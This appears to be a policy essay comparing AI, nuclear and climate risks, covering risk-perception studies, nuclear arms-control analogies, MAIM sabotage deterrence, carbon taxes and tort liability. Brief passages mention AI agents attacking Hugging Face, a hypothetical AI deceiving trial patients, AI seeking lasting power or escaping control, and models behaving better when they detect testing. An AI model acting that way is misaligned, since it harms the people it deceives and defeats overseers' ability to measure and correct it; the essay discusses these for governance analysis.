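People may accept a comparison without feeling the difference between its numbers. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it killed 290,000. Saving 9,000 lives is worth the same in both cases, but it seemed less impressive when the disease killed more people. Slovic calls this psychophysical numbing, and it resembles the way one more candle is obvious in a dark room but barely visible in a bright one.

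A simple way to describe numbing is

felt harm = deathsᵃ

with a below 1. If a is 0.5, a disaster has to kill 100 times as many people to feel 10 times as bad. This can reverse a ranking. The superforecasters' estimates from 2022 give AI somewhat more expected deaths than nuclear weapons if a catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people. If we replace deaths by their square root in the same calculation, nuclear weapons come out about 40% worse than AI, because numbing shrinks extinction the most.

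The value 0.5 is only an illustration, but *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, found a similar pattern among 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% to 100%. In the basic version, fewer than a quarter chose the second step. When the researchers added that survivors would have a long and much better future, about three quarters chose it.

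Most people in the basic version were probably thinking about the deaths and not about everyone who would never be born. That is a defensible moral view, and the first step does involve four times as many deaths. This result therefore differs from the one about grants, where people valued the same number of lives differently. It matters for comparisons with AI because much of the case for ranking AI above nuclear war depends on extinction being far worse than a catastrophe that some people survive.

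### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics of the 2023 statement often said that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud and discrimination. Elke Weber, who helped repeat the 1978 study, is associated with a more general idea, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that more fear of one danger leaves less for others. The evidence for it is mixed. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British people in 2019 and June 2020 and found that the pandemic had not noticeably reduced their concern about climate change.

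In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that either warned of catastrophe or described AI's present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms. People in every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

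This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. But the experiments measured the concern of individuals after they read a few headlines, which is much less exposure than years of news coverage. Talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects in newspapers and legislatures, where space and time are limited.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) complain instead that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public. They argue that people respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Several of the researchers work for campaigning or communications organisations, so they wanted to know which messages make people act. Messages that do so can still give a poor idea of which danger is larger.

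### Mistakes and values

Some scholars regard the public's rankings mainly as mistakes. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often 41 causes of death occur. On average, participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many. They overestimated vivid causes such as murder, which newspapers report, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm had led American regulators to spend huge sums on tiny risks. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to set priorities, with some protection from political pressure.

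Slovic argues that experts define risk more narrowly than the public does. A death count leaves out whether the victims agreed to the danger, whether they could have protected themselves, and whether someone else got the benefit. Starr had already found signs in 1969 that such factors matter to the public. A government has good reason to treat a skier's death differently from the death of someone poisoned by a factory.

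Both are partly right, and researchers can often separate mistaken beliefs from values by asking about each. Anyone who thinks murder kills as many Americans as strokes do is wrong about a fact, even though murder victims didn't consent to the risk. But wanting more spent on murder while knowing the figures is a value judgment. Most polls on AI, nuclear war and climate change measure only fear or concern, so their results mix beliefs and values.

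Consent and fairness also distinguish these three hazards from each other less than they distinguish skiing from nuclear power. Nobody in a neutral country agreed to risk famine after a nuclear war, few people had any say in the development of advanced AI, and future generations can't consent to a warmer climate. If anything, fairness should make climate change rank higher, because the countries that have emitted least often suffer most. Yet climate change probably scores lower on dread than nuclear war, because it is slow and most people contribute to it a little.

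Neither account explains the split between American parties well. In the Chicago Council's survey, 50% of Democrats but 9% of Republicans chose climate change as the most concerning threat to humanity. Half of Republicans chose nuclear war, and they were three times as likely as Democrats to choose AI (22% against 7%). The hazards are equally voluntary and controllable for both parties. Lack of knowledge isn't the whole explanation either. In a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people with opposing political values disagreed more about climate change the better they did on questions about science and numbers.

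People who give a danger the same rating in a poll can want opposite policies, perhaps partly because they have different beliefs about how the world will end. Dagens' *One in three Americans believe the world will end in their lifetime* reports on a survey of 3,400 people by Matthew Billet of the University of California, Irvine, in which about a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Those who thought climate change might be the cause were more likely to support environmental policies, while those who expected a religious prophecy to come true might see no point in trying to prevent it.

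Comparing the public with experts also requires an expert ranking. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers the same six hazards as RAND's assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, but that assessment didn't rank them, so it can't show that the public's ranking is wrong.

Around 2001, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a better method than polling. They gave small groups of people a sheet on each hazard in an imaginary school, from bus accidents to asthma. The sheet listed expected deaths, the worst case, how well scientists understood the risk and how much control people had over it. Participants ranked the hazards alone, discussed them and ranked them again. The method corrects mistakes about numbers but still lets people weigh control or fairness. A sheet on AI would have to give both the superforecasters' and the AI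 experts' estimates of extinction risk, and some groups would no doubt spend most of their time arguing about those estimates.

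## Policy lessons borrowed from nuclear control and carbon pricing

People who agree on how to rank dangers must still decide what to do about them. Many decide by analogy. They reason that if AI is like nuclear weapons, what worked for nuclear weapons should work for AI. Dan Hendrycks reasoned this way when he cited the world's cooperation to prevent nuclear war.

Two hazards can be equally dangerous and still need different policies. Vaccination ended smallpox, but it would do nothing about an asteroid. Vaccination worked partly because the smallpox virus infects only humans, so it couldn't keep spreading once enough people were immune. To judge a borrowed policy, we have to identify the feature that made it work and then ask whether AI has that feature. We should also check that the policy worked, since some nuclear ideas that people now propose for AI failed the first time.

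### What researchers take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, finds four areas of borrowing:

- the early years of a technology, when scientists and governments first try to control it
- rivalry between states, including arms races and deterrence
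- international bodies and treaties, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a favourite model
- domestic safety rules, such as those for nuclear power stations.

The studies usually justify the comparison by noting that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, affect the balance of power and could do harm worldwide. They also list differences. AI is software, it changes faster, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Inspectors would find AI harder to monitor, and governments agree less about its dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

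Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even if the two technologies aren't closely alike, though critics often dismiss it as useless because of these differences. Researchers can use concepts from it, such as deterrence, to explain exactly how today's rivalry differs from the Cold War. They can also learn which approaches failed. The analogy makes bold proposals respectable too, because statesmen once seriously considered handing atomic energy over to an international body.

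She is right that an imperfect analogy can still teach something, but even a warning applies only if the two cases share some feature. One of her examples is Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies obtained key ideas despite strict security. Ord concludes that an AI laboratory shouldn't postpone safety research in the hope that a secret lead will give it time later. This lesson holds only if AI laboratories leak too, and they probably do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, whose top levels mean withstanding attacks from well-resourced states.

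Hatz's selection method also favours the analogy, because she included only studies that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. A study that rejected the comparison without recommending anything would not be among the 43.

She finds the studies of domestic safety rules the most optimistic. Some propose requiring developers to show, before releasing a model, that its risks are below a fixed limit, as reactor operators must. But even Norman Rasmussen's estimate of reactor risk proved too low, and nobody has evidence as good as his for an advanced AI model. The rule would still shift the burden of proof to the developer, but officials would have to accept much rougher evidence.

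### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United States' plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work, so that no country could build a bomb. The United States, then the only country with bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

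According to the studies in Hatz's review, the plan failed because of growing hostility between the two countries, reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study she cites, stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to distrust any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. A treaty that froze AI at its present level would have this problem, because the country ahead at signing would stay ahead.

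The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better. Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and those that already had them promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate disarmament. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible because each superpower could by then destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further.

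For AI, this shared interest exists only in part. The United States and China both have good reason to keep a model that can design pathogens away from terrorists, so an agreement against misuse might serve both countries. It is harder to see why either would give up superintelligence while it still hoped to build it first and control the result. The nuclear precedent therefore offers more support for a treaty against the danger Bill Gates describes than for the worldwide ban Bernie Sanders would presumably need to make his American ban effective.

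### Inspecting uranium and counting chips

IAEA inspectors can measure a government's nuclear material instead of guessing its intentions. They weigh the material, seal containers and review camera footage to check that nothing has gone missing. Many researchers want to monitor AI in a similar way, through the advanced chips that developers need to train the strongest models.

| What helps an inspector | Nuclear material | AI chips |
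|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Few plants enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Few companies can make the most advanced chips |
| Easy detection | It is radioactive | They are not, though a large data centre is hard to hide |
| A line between peaceful and dangerous use | Most power reactors run on uranium far below bomb grade | The same chips can train a harmless or a dangerous model |
| A fixed minimum | Physics sets the amount that a bomb needs | The number needed falls as methods improve |
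| Control over the finished product | Every further bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy the model |

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) consider the need for scarce physical inputs, such as chips and nuclear material, the only important similarity between AI and nuclear weapons that favours control. They note that the United States and China have more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. They think governments can limit who builds the strongest models, but that preventing misuse or spread afterwards will be nearly impossible.

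The falling number of chips each project needs may be the bigger problem for a lasting treaty. If developers halve that number every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 3,000 in five years, and inspectors who watch only the largest data centres will miss it. Restrictions can speed up this decline. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue that American export rules pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently, and that one of them, DeepSeek, matched leading models at a fraction of the usual cost.

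Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He compared AI with past arms control and concluded that countries could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if they focused on chips and developed inspection methods in advance. This seems plausible for the next few years, while training the strongest models still takes enormous data centres. Such verification would give governments time, but not the lasting control that inspectors have over uranium.

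### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War, each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) adapted the idea to AI and called their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, mentions cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure as possible forms of sabotage.

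A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack that has already begun, while a state that relies on MAIM has to notice a project in time and stop it. An invented example shows why this is harder. Suppose that breaking the rules would gain a state 100 if it succeeded and lose it L if it failed, and that q is its chance of failure. The threat deters it if

q > 100 / (100 + L)

Suppose a nuclear attack or an AI project would each gain a country 100 units if it succeeded. Nuclear retaliation might make an attacker lose 10,000, so even a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack. A country whose AI project is sabotaged might lose only the equipment, say 20, so rivals need at least an 83% chance of stopping the project to deter it. If they have a 90% chance of noticing the project and a 90% chance that sabotage then works, the combined chance is 81%, which is too low.

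Critics doubt both of these chances. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries will find it harder to see one another's progress than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, objects that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage may not stop progress. A training run for a superintelligence may look much like any other training run, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so MAIM could slow AI development but not halt it for good.

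Rivals could make up for a low chance of success by threatening something worse than lost equipment. This would raise L but make the arrangement much more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if data centres became too secure for hackers, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at the wrong building. They also note that the threat works only if leaders already believe their rivals would carry it out. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect confrontations that could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be far less clear.

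The best defence of MAIM is that states may sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. There is some historical support for this view. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and most experts attribute the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010 to the United States and Israel. These attacks are a closer precedent for MAIM than mutual assured destruction is, but not an encouraging one, because they delayed the programmes without ending them, and Iraq expanded its secret weapons work after the bombing.

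Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence. An unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't determine which risk is greater.

### Restraining a profitable technology

All these nuclear policies restrained something that governments bought and owned. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone, *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* stresses that private companies have never competed to build larger and larger warheads. But investors are spending a significant share of the world's economy to make AI more capable. The page compares this to imaginary nuclear power stations that would earn more the further they enriched their uranium, until at some unknown level they ignited the atmosphere.

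That unknown level is disputed, but the point about money doesn't depend on it. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Contractors profited from warheads too, but their only customers were governments, which could cancel the orders. A government that restrains AI has to disappoint investors, employees and millions of paying users.

Private ownership of AI also helps regulators, because companies have to pay taxes and obey judges, whereas no court could fine the Soviet Union for building missiles. Policies for polluting industries might therefore suit AI better than arms control.

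### Why a tax suits carbon

The owner of a coal plant gets the income from its electricity, while people all over the world bear the damage from its emissions. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax such activities so that the people who profit from them also pay for the harm.

If the tax is $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a cement works that can avoid emitting a tonne for $60 will do so, while an airline that would have to spend $400 will pay the tax. Emissions fall where it is cheapest to cut them, and officials don't need to know in advance where that is.

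Carbon pricing works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does nearly the same harm whoever emits it, and because officials can calculate a company's emissions from the fuel it burns. Economists disagree widely about the social cost of carbon, but once a government picks a figure, it can charge emitters in proportion to their emissions. The European Union has priced emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005 by making companies hold tradable permits. Those emissions have fallen by about half, though subsidies for wind and solar power also helped. The main weakness is political, since less than a third of the world's emissions are priced.

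Gabriel Weil, an American law professor who used to campaign for a carbon tax, thinks AI lacks the features that make such a tax work. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, he explains that two AI systems of the same size can carry very different risks, because one developer may have taken far more care. A tax on size would charge both the same. He would like to tax only misalignment, meaning a system's tendency to act against its developers' intentions, but nobody can measure that before release. If officials could measure it, he adds, they might just decide whether to allow the system instead of taxing it.

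The risk from an AI model also depends on when it is built relative to its rivals. A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much climate damage as one, but the first company to build a model with some dangerous ability may create most of the risk, because it shows rivals that the ability is possible and brings the next step closer. A company that builds a similar model two years later may add little risk. A fixed charge per model or per unit of computing would therefore undercharge the leader and overcharge the followers. One remedy would be to tax only models near or beyond the current frontier.

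That remedy would be a mistake if the danger came from each company's own blunders. If every company with a dangerous model has an independent 1% chance each year of losing control of it, the tenth company adds 0.91 percentage points to the total risk, almost as much as the first. A good tax would have to reflect which kind of danger matters more, and experts disagree about that.

### Making developers pay for near misses

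In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) prefers liability, under which victims sue for the harm they suffer, because someone harmed by an AI system can often identify the system and the company behind it. A farmer who loses a crop to drought, by contrast, can't sue everyone who has ever burned coal. AI companies also know their own systems better than regulators do, and the prospect of lawsuits would give them a reason to look for safety measures that no rule requires.

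Ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe, because it would bankrupt the company or leave no courts to order payment. Weil's solution is to charge for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving them. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that disaster is

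0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each patient would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

Punitive damages of $2 billion are large enough only if the company could be sure that a smaller accident would happen and lead to a lawsuit. If the chance of that were 10%, the damages would have to be $20 billion for the company to expect to pay $2 billion on average when it decided whether to release the system. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which covers about 1,000 deaths at $10 million per life.

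Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. For the attack on Hugging Face, one expert witness might put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, which would make the expected harm $1 million or $1 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. American courts would also have to change their practice, since they normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and rarely let them far exceed compensatory damages.

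The hardest limit on liability is still that damage can exceed a company's assets. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States. He proposes that when one AI company can't fully pay for a catastrophe, the others should have to cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is. Companies would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety research. But Friedman would estimate riskiness from computing, model size and revenue, and Weil considers such measures too crude for a tax. A disaster as costly as the pandemic might also bankrupt the whole industry.

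Another approach comes from nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American reactors to buy insurance up to a limit and leaves the public with most of the risk above it. Weil rejects this approach for AI. He argues that regulators can rely on rules for reactors because they know how to make them safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make very capable AI safe. He would require developers to buy more insurance as their models become more capable. But if insurers won't write policies above $10 billion, requiring $1 trillion of cover for a model would ban it for any company that couldn't put up the money itself.

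Weil admits that liability has other gaps. It fails if smaller accidents rarely come before a catastrophe, and American judgments may have little effect on a developer abroad. Liability also doesn't cover a company whose published model helps a foreign laboratory catch up and so pushes a third company into carelessness.

### What the proposed taxes would charge for

American politicians are discussing several taxes on AI, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes the main ones. The table also includes Bornstein and Bedi's academic proposal, under which companies would trade a limited number of permits.

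| Proposal | What it charges | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Large AI companies, once, in shares | To give the public part of the gains |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology companies | To pay for help for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's AI tax | AI companies, with attention to data centres' energy use | To make them pay for costs they impose on others |
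| Virginia's tax | Electricity used by data centres | To charge for their electricity use |
| Bornstein and Bedi's permits | Computing used to run AI models | To cut emissions and help small companies compete |

None of these prices catastrophic risk. Virginia's tax prices electricity, Bornstein and Bedi's permits price computing, and Sanders's and Kelly's plans mainly raise money.

A tax on catastrophic risk would have to equal the expected harm from a catastrophe. If we value each life at $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a harm of $80 quadrillion. The tax on a model with a one in a million chance of causing extinction would be $80 billion, and the tax on a model with a one in a billion chance would be $80 million. No test can distinguish these two models. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of such catastrophes inherently speculative.

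They suggest windfall taxes, which apply to unusually high profits, as a possible response to the dangers of large models. They acknowledge that a company wouldn't pay more under such a tax for taking an additional risk. A careful company and a reckless one with the same profits would owe the same amount.

A tax on computing might reduce catastrophic risk indirectly by slowing the growth of the largest models. But it would reward developers for needing fewer chips, which would make monitoring chips less effective. Bornstein and Bedi hope more competition would keep a few companies from gaining unchecked power over AI. A supporter of non-proliferation would want less competition, because inspectors can watch three companies more easily than 300.

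These taxes could help most by paying for inspectors. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models, no more than $10 million for 2026. Even a tax based on a poor measure of danger could fund inspectors to develop a more accurate one, if the law reserved the money for them.

### Hiroshima, the thermometer and AI

Governments seldom adopt expensive safeguards because of a calculation alone. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that AI governance won't require a similar catastrophe.

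Hiroshima made everyone take the bomb seriously, but it didn't produce agreement. The Baruch Plan failed soon afterwards, and Stalin responded to the bombing by speeding up his nuclear programme. The lasting agreements came after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A near miss that frightened both sides seems to have done more for cooperation than a catastrophe that showed one side how much it could gain. A spectacular demonstration of AI's power could likewise persuade governments to race to develop it.

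The warning about climate change came from measurements. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958 and showed that it was rising every year. Temperature records later showed the warming, and governments signed a climate treaty in 1992. Yet yearly emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60% since 1990. Governments can respond to measurements faster, as they did with the ozone layer. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and countries agreed to limit the gases responsible in 1987. Those gases had far fewer producers, and chemical companies could develop substitutes.

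A useful warning about AI would have to come while people could still change course, and it would have to point to the right danger. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus would be the closest equivalent of Hiroshima and would probably lead to strict controls on biological knowledge, but it would provide little evidence about whether AI can escape human control. An AI system that tried to gain lasting power and failed would provide much better evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came nowhere near this, which is partly why people can still see the incident as either a warning or an ordinary security failure.

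Regular measurement might be more useful than a single shock. Each year, a public body could count losses of control per million hours of agents' work, using the same definition for every company. If reporting were compulsory, a rising rate would be hard to dismiss. But AI would still be harder to measure than the climate, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.
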